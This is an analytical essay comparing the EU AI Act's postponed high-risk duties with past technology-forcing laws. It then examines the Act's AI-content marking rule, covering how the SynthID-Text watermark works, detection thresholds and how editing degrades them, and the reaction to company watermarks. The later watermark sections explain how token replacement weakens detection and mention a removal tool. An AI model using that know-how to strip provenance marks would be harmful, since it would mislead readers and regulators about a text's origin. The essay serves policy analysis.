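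Several of the other changes had nothing to do with missing standards, so competitiveness clearly mattered to the package. The amendment softened the duty to train staff in using AI, simplified the registration of some systems and extended small firms' privileges to somewhat larger ones. It also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and into the separate law on machines. But the same regulation added the ban on nudification apps, so it was not purely deregulation. European banks, which use AI to judge borrowers, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). They benefit from the delay, but their reaction doesn't show that they caused it.

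A more serious suspicion is that large companies slowed the drafting. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few big technology firms dominate the committee. The Commission answered that, in a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's members. But the Commission has no official figures, and a head count doesn't measure influence. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the minutes either, because the committee keeps its working papers confidential and its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Until that happens, it remains possible but unproved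 that companies stalled the standards.

Neither the standards nor the national authorities would have been ready in August 2026, whatever the politics. Politics had more influence on the EU's response. The EU could have started the duties on time and promised not to fine companies that made an honest effort, or started with the areas that needed the fewest standards.

### Whether the duties needed the standards

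Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the high-risk duties could legally have applied without them. In seven of the eight listed areas, including hiring, education and credit, providers assess their own systems without an outside body. They would have had to show compliance without the presumption of conformity that comes from following the standards. This would have been possible but expensive and uncertain, especially for small firms.

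Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the exception, because their providers may assess their own systems only if they have followed harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need approval from an outside body that a national authority has designated. With no standards, no common specifications and few designated bodies, some providers would have had no lawful way to sell a new system. This is the strongest argument for postponing the duties, but it would have justified a much narrower delay.

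By comparison, the same Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began on schedule in August 2025, with the code of practice standing in for standards. According to the Parliament's briefing, the Commission had still not requested those standards in October 2026.

Tests of the most capable models are, if anything, less mature than tests of hiring software, so the maturity of the science can't explain the difference between the two cases. The number of companies and regulators probably matters more. The general-purpose rules affect a modest number of developers, many with large legal departments, and one regulator in Brussels supervises them, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands of firms and authorities in 27 countries. A code works less well for thousands of firms, such as recruitment agencies, than for a few dozen companies that can discuss it with officials.

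### Colorado and New York

Colorado's AI Act also helps to separate the effect of missing standards from other causes of delay. The law, passed in May 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. It pointed companies to existing frameworks for managing risk, including one from NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that the European Commission had turned down, so Colorado had its standards from the beginning. In August 2025 its legislators still postponed the law from February to June 2026, because companies and consumer groups could not agree on changes and the legislators wanted another session to rewrite it. The dispute was largely about who should be liable and how much paperwork small businesses could bear.

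New York City took the opposite course and chose a simple measurement. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 has complied once it publishes the figure. The ratio is only one of the competing measures of fairness, but the city chose it and began enforcing the law in July 2023, after two postponements to finish its rules.

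The measurement worked well enough, but the law had little effect. Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues examined 391 employers' websites in early 2024 and found 18 audit reports. An employer needs an audit only if its software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether it does, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

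## What happened when earlier laws demanded technology that did not exist

When Europe's standards ran late, the EU moved the deadline. In 1970, the US Congress instead set carmakers a deadline for emissions cuts that no car on sale came close to meeting. Amendments to the Clean Air Act required cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. People who believe that mandates produce tools often cite this law. It did largely work, but engineers knew more at the start than the usual account suggests.

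### Cleaner car exhausts

When Congress set limits on car exhaust, no car on sale could meet them, but engineers had known the likely solution for more than a decade. Dexter (1979) shows this in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, while Equitable Growth (2016), an American think tank, gives the usual account that no existing technology could meet the limits. The likely solution was the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over metals such as platinum that speed up the reactions turning pollutants into harmless gases. Industry already used converters on other machinery in the 1950s. In 1957 the carmakers' own researchers called them the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, but warned readers not to expect them on cars soon.

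California already had reason to doubt the industry's estimates. A 1963 state law made exhaust controls compulsory once officials certified that practical devices were available at a reasonable cost. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could equip the 1966 models with devices of their own, none of which were catalytic converters.

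The 1970 law therefore mostly forced companies to finish and adopt a known device. This fits the definition in the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), which applies "technology-forcing" only to limits already shown to be feasible in experiments or pilot projects. Officials could also check the result, because a laboratory could run a car through a fixed test and measure its pollution per mile. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published that procedure with the limits in June 1971. Lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, so the EPA also made rules to get unleaded petrol into filling stations, which carmakers could not have done alone.

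### A forecast that did not convince the judges

Congress let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for a year, but only if companies had tried in good faith to meet them, the technology was not available, and a National Academy of Sciences study did not contradict the companies. Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester asked for the suspension in 1972, and the EPA refused. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the agency.

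The EPA had data on about 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles for which a car had to stay clean. The agency therefore relied on a forecast:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

One Chrysler car emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. The EPA multiplied that figure by 0.67 to account for aging, which assumed the car would get cleaner with age, and got 0.18 grams, under the limit of 0.41. The Academy had used a factor of 2.5 in its own work, which would put the same car over the limit at 0.68 grams. General Motors had tested few converters of the right kind, so the EPA took exhaust readings from GM cars without converters and calculated how much a converter tested mainly on Fords would change those readings.

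The judges agreed that the EPA could count on further progress before 1975. But the companies had produced test results, so the agency had to show that its forecasting method was reliable. It had not even estimated the method's margin of error.

The court also considered whether keeping an impossible limit would be a worse mistake than delaying a feasible one. An EPA official had argued that the agency could always relax a limit that proved impossible but could not recover a year lost to needless delay. The judges replied that a late relaxation would hurt the company that had done best. Ford seemed to be ahead, and might end up selling cleaner cars that drove worse than those of rivals the government had excused. European companies that prepared early for August 2026 could make a similar complaint. The court did not think the government would ever shut the industry down, because about one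 American job in seven depended on it.

The EPA then granted the one-year delay but set interim limits, including 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, that were strict enough to change the cars. The share of new cars with a catalyst rose from zero in 1974 to 81 percent in 1975, according to the National Research Council. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) report in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* that the full cut in hydrocarbons was delayed until 1980 and the full cut in carbon monoxide until 1981, while Congress loosened the target for nitrogen oxides. Still, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues calculate in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99 percent since 1967.

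Controlling nitrogen oxides required something closer to an invention. A "three-way" catalyst removes all three pollutants, but only if an oxygen sensor and precise controls keep the engine's mixture near 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called such a catalyst "a theoretical possibility". In 1976 a Volvo fitted with one met the original limits that the industry had said it couldn't meet. Dexter gives much of the credit to outside catalyst makers and to Volvo and Saab. Rising Swedish costs were hurting the two carmakers' American sales, and they wanted a selling point other than price. Using patent data, Lee and colleagues found that the rules stimulated innovation and that American firms gained on foreign ones. Both accounts may be right, because a company can patent many inventions and still let a competitor bring the technology to market first.

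### The drug law of 1962

Eight years earlier, Congress had changed the drug laws to require a kind of evidence rather than a device. Since 1938, American drugmakers had needed to show only that a new drug was safe. After the thalidomide disaster, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments also required them to show that the drug worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.

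Scientists already knew how to run controlled trials. British researchers had published a randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948, and more than a million American schoolchildren took part in a polio vaccine trial in 1954. But few companies ran such trials routinely, and many relied on doctors' favourable reports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took until 1970 to specify in detail what a proper study needed, such as a comparison group and safeguards against bias in choosing who received the drug. In 1973 the Supreme Court backed the FDA's strict reading of the law.

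The duty therefore came eight years before the detailed standard, a sequence that the Sixth Circuit would not allow for airbags. This sequence was easier to defend for drugs because the FDA judged each company's evidence before sale. A drug company with a weak study could run another, while a carmaker that failed a test with an unreliable dummy faced penalties and recalls.

The FDA also applied the new requirement to drugs it had approved before 1962, and by 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had also cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics answered that the decline had begun earlier and had also happened in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of it.

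### Airbags after the dummy

The Sixth Circuit rejected the US vehicle safety agency NHTSA's test dummy, but not its demand for airbags. Airbags were fairly advanced by then. General Motors had announced automatic protection for all its 1975 cars, and Ford had delivered the first of 200 airbag cars to the insurer Allstate. NHTSA wanted airbags because only 20 to 30 percent of people wore lap belts, and at most 5 percent also wore a shoulder harness.

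NHTSA issued a better dummy specification in 1973, but airbags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 models. The missing test can explain only a year or two of the delay. According to *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, a later appeals court decision, the 1972 rule failed in Congress as well as in the courts. Until airbags arrived, carmakers could comply by fitting an "interlock", which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. The device worked, but drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress forbade NHTSA to require it and gave itself a veto over airbag rules. The Reagan administration dropped the airbag requirement in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled two years later that it had not properly justified doing so.

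### Truck brakes that failed in use

NHTSA's rule for heavy trucks seemed to have an easier start. In 1970 the agency proposed that a truck travelling at 60 mph should stop within 217 feet without locking its wheels for more than a moment. In practice this required antilock brakes, in which a small computer releases the brake when a wheel starts to lock. Some cars and aircraft already had them, and some trucks could easily stop within the required distance. NHTSA put the rule into force for trucks in March 1975. By 1976, it had relaxed the stopping distance several times, to 293 feet.

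Problems appeared when mass production began. One manufacturer had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. The haulage company Consolidated Freightways checked its new trailers and found that 65 percent of the antilock devices had malfunctioned, and a check by General Motors found 59 percent not working. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some drivers disconnected the warning light because it flashed all the time, and the bus company Greyhound disconnected the whole system on delivery. The number of vehicles checked was small, but the failures mattered because manufacturers had also fitted stronger front brakes, so a new truck with a failed antilock device could be harder to control than an old truck.

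NHTSA had done almost nothing to find out whether the brakes on the new tractor-trailers were reliable in use. It admitted in court that it had run no compliance tests in the year after the rule took effect, and it had tried out only three of the vehicles. In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit struck down the 60 mph stopping distances until the agency could show that the brakes were reliable.

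The judges also found fault with the test, though for a different reason than in the dummy case. The rule specified how slippery the test road had to be, and they accepted this as objective because identical conditions would give identical results. But the grip of a real road changes with weather and wear, so a manufacturer could be sure of passing only by testing on a much more slippery surface than the rule required. NHTSA said it allowed for this by testing on a grippier road, but the court held that manufacturers were entitled to rely on written criteria rather than informal assurances.

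American manufacturers then stopped developing the brakes. According to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), one producer's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984. Development continued abroad, and by 1987 Western Europe had about 1.5 million trucks and tractors with antilock brakes. Smolkin (1993), then NHTSA's acting head, told a senator that the ruling had effectively barred a new requirement until the agency had evidence of reliability. NHTSA tested brakes on a track in the early 1980s and later put 200 antilock-equipped tractors into ordinary service for two years, and 19 antilock components failed in that time. It required the brakes again in 1995, starting with tractors built from March 1997. The first mandate may have delayed antilock brakes on American trucks by discrediting them, although buyers who had been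 disconnecting the devices were probably not going to buy better ones quickly.

### The smart gun that nobody wanted to sell first

New Jersey tried to avoid demanding a product before it existed. Its Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 would eventually limit dealers' sales of new handguns to "personalised" or smart guns, which only an authorised user can fire. The limit would take effect three years after the state's attorney general confirmed that such a gun was on sale somewhere in the United States.

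New Jersey's law gave dealers a reason not to be the first to sell a smart gun, because a shop in California that stocked one could limit which handguns people in New Jersey could buy. In 2014 the German company Armatix had a pistol that fired only near a matching wristwatch. Dealers in California and Maryland planned to sell it but gave up after protests and threats from gun owners. New Jersey's attorney general then decided that the pistol did not trigger the law, because anyone could fire it if the watch was within about ten inches.

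New Jersey's 2002 law was one of several things that discouraged manufacturers. Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson after it made a deal with the federal government in 2000 that included work on smart guns. Buyers also doubted the technology, and in 2017 a hacker defeated the Armatix pistol with cheap magnets. But even the law's main sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, came to see the mandate as an obstacle, and the state replaced it in 2019. Under the new law, a commission sets performance standards and approves models, and dealers must then offer at least one approved model alongside ordinary guns.

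The EU's rejected conditional start would have carried less of this danger, because officials rather than a seller would have triggered it, and final dates would have applied regardless. An AI law that made a safeguard compulsory as soon as one developer offered it would repeat New Jersey's mistake.

### Scanning encrypted messages

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, a power that may depend on a tool nobody can build. Ofcom can order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. It can also order a company to make its best efforts to develop such technology. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message.

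Companies have matched unencrypted images against lists of known abuse images for years. The obvious way to check encrypted messages is to scan them on the user's phone before they are encrypted. Apple announced such a system for photographs in 2021, and within weeks researchers had made harmless images that its matching program mistook for other images. Apple abandoned the plan the following year. Signal and WhatsApp said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption.

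Testers can measure how accurately a scanner recognises images, but even small error rates matter when people send so many. If people sent a billion images a day, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag 100,000 innocent images daily. The harder dispute is whether a message is still private if a program inspects it before it is sent. Better accuracy can't settle that, because critics object to the scanning itself.

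Before the Act passed, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. In December 2024, more than a year after the Act became law, Ofcom was still consulting on those standards, and the power has so far served mainly as a warning.

### What separated the successes from the failures

| Demand | Was there a working prototype? | Was there a usable test? | Who gained by meeting it? | What followed |
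|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner exhausts, 1970 | Yes, except for nitrogen oxides | Yes, from 1971 | Catalyst makers; later Volvo and Saab | Catalysts on most cars in 1975; full cuts five or six years late |
| Proof that drugs work, 1962 | Yes, the controlled trial | Detailed rules in 1970 | Makers of effective drugs | Controlled trials became routine |
| Airbags, 1970 | Yes | Not until 1973 | Airbag suppliers, insurers | In all new cars from the 1998 models |
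| Antilock truck brakes, 1971 | Yes, but not reliable in mass production | Only on paper | Brake suppliers | Struck down in 1978, required again in 1995 |
| Smart guns, 2002 | Early models | No performance standard | Hardly anyone | Replaced in 2019 |
| Scanning of encrypted messages, 2023 | Only by scanning before encryption | For accuracy, not for privacy | Suppliers of scanning software | Ofcom still consulting on standards in late 2024 |

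None of these laws produced a tool without an existing prototype, and the truck brakes show that a prototype was not enough by itself. By this standard, a government could reasonably require location checks on AI chips or filters that block requests for help with weapons. It could not reasonably require proof that a model has no hidden objectives, or a guarantee that safeguards will survive in a model that anyone can download and retrain. Such a guarantee conflicts with letting anyone retrain the model, much as scanning conflicts with privacy.

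The exhaust limit also gave companies a number they could check themselves. Testers can measure only a few AI dangers, such as hacking, that clearly. Regulators will be tempted to forecast that a safeguard will soon be ready, as the EPA did with converters. *International Harvester* is a good guide for them. They may forecast, but they should publish the method and its margin of error.

Outside suppliers helped regulators because they could contradict the industry. Devices submitted by independent companies showed California in 1964 that exhaust controls were practical. AI developers build most of their own safeguards, so a regulator has fewer people to ask. Independent evaluators with access to the models could fill part of that role. So could a competing developer that saw an advantage in going first, as Volvo did.

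Deadlines worked when extensions were limited and came with conditions. Congress allowed carmakers a one-year extension, asked an independent academy for its view, and let the EPA set interim limits that still put catalysts on most cars. Later postponements weakened the schedule but did not return carmakers to the old limits. The EU set no interim version of its high-risk AI duties when it postponed them by at least a year. The American car industry was also too important to shut down. A government would find it similarly hard to halt every leading AI developer at once, though the case of Anthropic's Fable shows that it can stop one.

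Regulators also have to monitor what happens after the deadline. NHTSA relied heavily on manufacturers' assurances while drivers were pulling out wires. Similarly, an AI filter that passes every test before release may block so many harmless requests that users switch to a model without one. Regulators would see this from incident reports and tests on deployed systems, which need to begin when the requirement takes effect.

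The biggest difference between the old cases and AI is how fast the technology changes. NHTSA's road trial of antilock brakes took two years, and the brakes did not change much in that time. AI models improve so quickly that few people would still be using the ones tested by the end of a two-year trial. This is a reason to prefer wording like that of the 1962 drug law to a fixed limit such as 0.41 grams. Congress required companies to produce good evidence and left experts to decide what a good study was. But the FDA could keep a drug off the market until it had the evidence, and without that power companies would have had much less reason to run the trials.

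## Mandatory marking of AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. When the EU adopted the rule in 2024, companies already had working marks, but nobody had a mark for text that would survive thorough rewriting. The rule allows for this limit. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026), a provider's solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In deciding what is feasible, the provider may consider the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

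The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, under the amendment that also postponed the high-risk duties. Tools that only help with standard editing, without substantially changing what the user supplied, are exempt. People who publish AI content have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes. They must do the same for AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

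### A code in nine months

This time the Commission did not wait for CEN and CENELEC. Its AI Office began work on a code of practice in September 2025, and six independent experts led the drafting with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The final code appeared on 10 June 2026. By then, none of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems three years earlier was finished.

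The code is based on the finding that no single technique currently satisfies Article 50(2) for every type of content, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. Signatories therefore generally record a file's origin in digitally signed metadata and hide a watermark in the content itself. A screenshot loses the metadata but can keep the watermark. Logs of past outputs can supplement these two methods but not replace them, according to the law firm PLMJ.

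Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry a note, so the code accepts a watermark alone for free-form text. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories have to watermark only texts longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) reports that a provider may also restrict access to its text detector while the results are unreliable enough to mislead people, provided that verified experts with a legitimate need can still use it.

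About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday report in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) that the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Meta, which had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, but a company that does not sign has to convince each national authority that its own method is adequate.

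### What China and California chose

China moved earlier. The European Parliament's 2023 briefing *Generative AI and watermarking* mentioned Chinese steps against AI images without watermarks. In March 2025, Chinese regulators issued broader labelling measures, effective 1 September that year. The measures require providers to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead the public, including text, and to write a hidden label into the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label when users upload files. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks. A line at the top of an article saying that a machine wrote it can be added without statistical methods, though anyone can delete it.

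California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text, the medium in which marks are weakest. As amended in October 2025, it was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, the same date as the European duty. It requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure that is very hard to remove, again only as far as technically feasible. They must also offer the public a free detector, which Europe's code lets text providers withhold.

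### How a text watermark works

Software can hide a pattern in a photograph by changing millions of pixels very slightly, but text has nothing comparable to change. A text watermark uses choices that the model makes at random anyway. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and the model normally uses a random number to choose.

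SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces that random number with one that the holder of a secret key can calculate again later. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, as usual.
2. The software draws two candidates at random according to those probabilities. It may draw the same token twice.
3. It combines the secret key, the four preceding tokens and each candidate to give the candidate a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores look like coin flips.
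4. The candidate with the higher score becomes the next token. If the scores are equal, chance decides.

The full version runs several rounds of this contest for each token. To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the original question. It recalculates and averages the tokens' scores. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text a little more.

How much more depends on how much choice the model had. If the two candidates are the same token, its score is 1 half the time. If they differ, the software has two chances to find a 1, so the winner scores 1 three quarters of the time. Let C be the probability that the two draws coincide. Then

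probability of a 1 = ½ × C + ¾ × (1 − C) = ½ + (1 − C)/4

The last term is the bias that the detector tests for. If two words are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the bias is 0.125. With probabilities of 72 and 28 percent, the bias is about 0.1. After "2 + 2 =", only one continuation is sensible, so C is close to 1 and the bias is close to 0. This is why Anthropic expects a weaker mark in factual passages and computer code.

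In this form the watermark does not, on average, make any word more likely than it would be without it, because the scores favour different words in different contexts. Researchers call such a scheme non-distortionary. A small drawback is that repeated answers to the same question become more alike. Some other watermarks raise the probability of words on a secret list, and SynthID-Text has a stronger setting that also distorts the model's word probabilities. These watermarks are easier to detect but somewhat reduce the quality of the text.

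### How much text a detector needs

Even ordinary text will sometimes average above 0.5 by luck, so the detector needs a threshold. Delbianco and colleagues use a cautious one. For a text of n tokens and a false-alarm probability α, the detector reports a watermark if

average score > ½ + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and α is 1 percent. Watermarked text then averages 0.6, which reaches the threshold when

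n = ln(100) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 230 tokens

Editing can weaken a watermark quickly. Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil five scores. If someone replaces one token in ten at random, 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the scores survive. The detector can't identify the surviving scores and has to average all of them, so the bias falls from 0.1 to 0.059. The length of text needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the bias, so it rises from 230 tokens to about 660.

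At those lengths the average watermarked text only just reaches the threshold, so the detector still misses about half of watermarked texts. The table also gives the lengths at which the detector would catch 95 percent, and it includes figures from a less cautious approximation in the same paper, for the same bias and false-alarm level.

| Watermarked texts caught | Method | Tokens, unedited | Tokens, one in ten replaced |
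|---|---|---|---|
| About half | Cautious | 230 | 660 |
| About half | Approximate | 135 | 390 |
| 95 percent | Cautious | 750 | 2,160 |
| 95 percent | Approximate | 390 | 1,130 |

At the code's 200-token threshold, a detector would therefore have roughly an even chance of finding the mark in unedited text, but 200 tokens would be too few after light editing. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues with one token in ten replaced, the detector confirmed the mark in 24 percent of watermarked texts of 200 tokens, against 90 percent at 3,200. About two thirds of the 200-token texts gave an inconclusive result. This doesn't make the 200-token rule a mistake, because the rule only sets when a provider must apply the mark. But a teacher or an official would be wrong to treat 200 tokens as the length at which a detector becomes trustworthy.

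Anyone accusing a student would also want a false-alarm rate much lower than 1 percent. At 1 percent, a university that checks 10,000 essays, 500 of them watermarked, would flag 95 essays without a watermark. If its detector caught 39 percent of the watermarked essays, about a third of its accusations would be false. Lowering the rate to one in a million takes about 690 tokens of unedited text on the cautious calculation.

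### What cannot be built

In 2024 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that "strong" watermarks, which no efficient attacker can remove without making the content worse, are impossible under two main assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether a changed version is still as good as the original, and to keep producing changed versions, a fair share of which are still good. The attacker doesn't need the watermark's key. These assumptions probably become easier to meet as freely available models get better at writing.

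Delbianco and colleagues stress that some watermarks remain useful despite the result. Many people who paste an AI answer into an email or a review don't try to hide it. The theorem concerns people who try to hide it, including the propagandists and fraudsters whom the law most needs to catch.

The alternative is software that looks for a machine's style without any key. OpenAI withdrew a tool of this kind in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues showed that there is a limit on all such tools. Let d measure, from 0 to 1, how far the model's texts differ statistically from human ones. The probability that a detector ranks a random machine text as more suspicious than a random human one is at most

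½ + d − d²/2

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.2, even the best detector, given one text of each kind, can pick out the AI text at most 68 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. This distance shrinks as models write more like people. A watermark keeps it from shrinking, and only the provider can build one in, so the law has good reason to put the duty to mark on the provider.

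### Why companies marked text in 2026

Text watermarking had been available for some time. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* traces the method back to a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sketched at OpenAI in 2022. OpenAI built a text watermark but said in 2024 that it was not releasing it. It expected even a low false-alarm rate to produce many wrong accusations at its scale, and feared that detection would hurt non-native speakers most, because they rely more on AI to write. Google added SynthID-Text to its Gemini products that year, though it had no duty to do so. Watermarking is easier for images, but *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) found that only a minority of 50 widely used generators marked their output adequately.

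Anthropic announced its text watermark on 11 August 2026, nine days after the duty began, and said the watermark was meant to comply with the AI Act. The mark is a version of SynthID-Text, and users can't turn it off. Anthropic applied it worldwide because the company had no lasting way to limit it to Europe. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has since extended it to older models, including Claude Opus 3.

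OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own method, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, the watermark stays off unless a business customer turns it on. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI still described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, so its assessment of the technique seems to have changed less than its legal position.

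Much like the exhaust limits, the mandate therefore got companies to adopt something they already knew how to make. It also reversed a decision OpenAI had made for its own reasons. Google's example shows that some marking would have come anyway.

### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, thousands of people were arguing about it online. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the complaints into four types. Users said that the watermark made the output worse, especially code; that it secretly identified them; that anyone could remove it, so it was useless; and that nobody could avoid it. The last two complaints contradict each other. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A program advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub in a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

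404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care* accused AI companies of treating words as interchangeable. A writer may well object to that, but the objection applies to any language model that chooses at random between words like "overcast" and "grey", whether or not it uses a watermarking key.

The complaint about proofreading has more merit. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude only to tidy up or translate a release might give it an AI watermark. Stan's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) pointed out that the Act exempts such editing, and also lets a publisher print a fully AI-written article without a label if an editor takes responsibility. Anthropic replied that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's own words to carry a detectable mark. It concedes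 that translations are fully marked and that the detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Most readers will take a positive result to mean that Claude wrote the text, when it may only have translated or heavily edited it.

### Tests on prose and code

Nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude's answers with and without the mark. Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two smaller models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open questions with and without the watermark, using the same random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices). It then answered them again without the watermark from a different seed, to show how much two ordinary runs differ. The models also wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems under each condition.

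| Measurement | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the prose's perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with only a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Programs that passed their tests, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Programs that passed their tests, watermarked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
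| Detection score on code (0.5 is guessing) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and a rise can indicate worse writing. On prose, the watermark changed perplexity no more than a new seed did, and a blind comparison by another model showed no clear preference between marked and unmarked answers. On code, Gemma's score did not drop, while Llama's fell by about three percentage points. Llama's loss is probably real, because its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero and a new seed alone caused no comparable drop. The interval also extends slightly past the five-point limit the researchers had set in advance for a negligible loss, so the true loss could be large enough to matter.

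The detector hardly worked on code, because programs are short and leave little choice in how they are written. Between 25 and 31 percent of the solutions were identical with and without the watermark. Users complained about the watermark's effect on code, but it did little harm to their programs.

These figures come from two small models, English questions and a simple detector that only averages the scores. Google also supplies a trained detector, which may do better. OpenAI reports that textGrain's detector finds about 80 percent of 200-token passages and 95 percent of 400-token passages on psychology, also at a false-alarm target of 1 percent. It does substantially worse on mathematics, and detection falls to 17 percent when someone changes a quarter of the words. This fits the arithmetic for SynthID-Text, where changing a quarter of the tokens leaves 0.75⁵, or 24 percent, of the bias.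 OpenAI's higher figures for untouched text may reflect a better method, a better detector or more favourable passages, but outsiders can't yet tell which.

### What outsiders still can't check

Nemecek and colleagues sorted Anthropic's assurances about Claude's watermark by what it would take to confirm them. Outsiders could check only one on Claude itself, the claim that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and it held up. To check that the watermark doesn't affect quality, they would need pairs of answers from Claude with and without it, which Anthropic could produce by changing a setting. They would also need to know whether the watermark switches off where the model has little choice of next word, and for how much of the output. If it does, much of Claude's code may be unmarked.

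Anthropic says that its mark can't be traced to a person or organisation, but outsiders can't confirm or disprove this. The published SynthID-Text method carries no information about the user. However, a company could give every customer a different key, then identify the account that produced a text by finding which key matches. The text would look the same either way. To check, an auditor would have to inspect how the company creates and assigns its keys, and no body currently has the authority or accreditation to do so.

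The detectors are mostly closed as well. Anthropic's is in a private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and OpenAI's is open only to researchers and expert organisations it approves. On 2 December, the day the transition period ended, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) quoted Aaronson as "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective way to check a text.

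Caution about public detectors is reasonable. A detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would lead to many false accusations, and people could use it to check whether they had removed a mark. But Delbianco and colleagues point out that the code creates a perverse incentive. A provider may restrict its detector only while the detector is unreliable, so improving it means losing control over who can use it.

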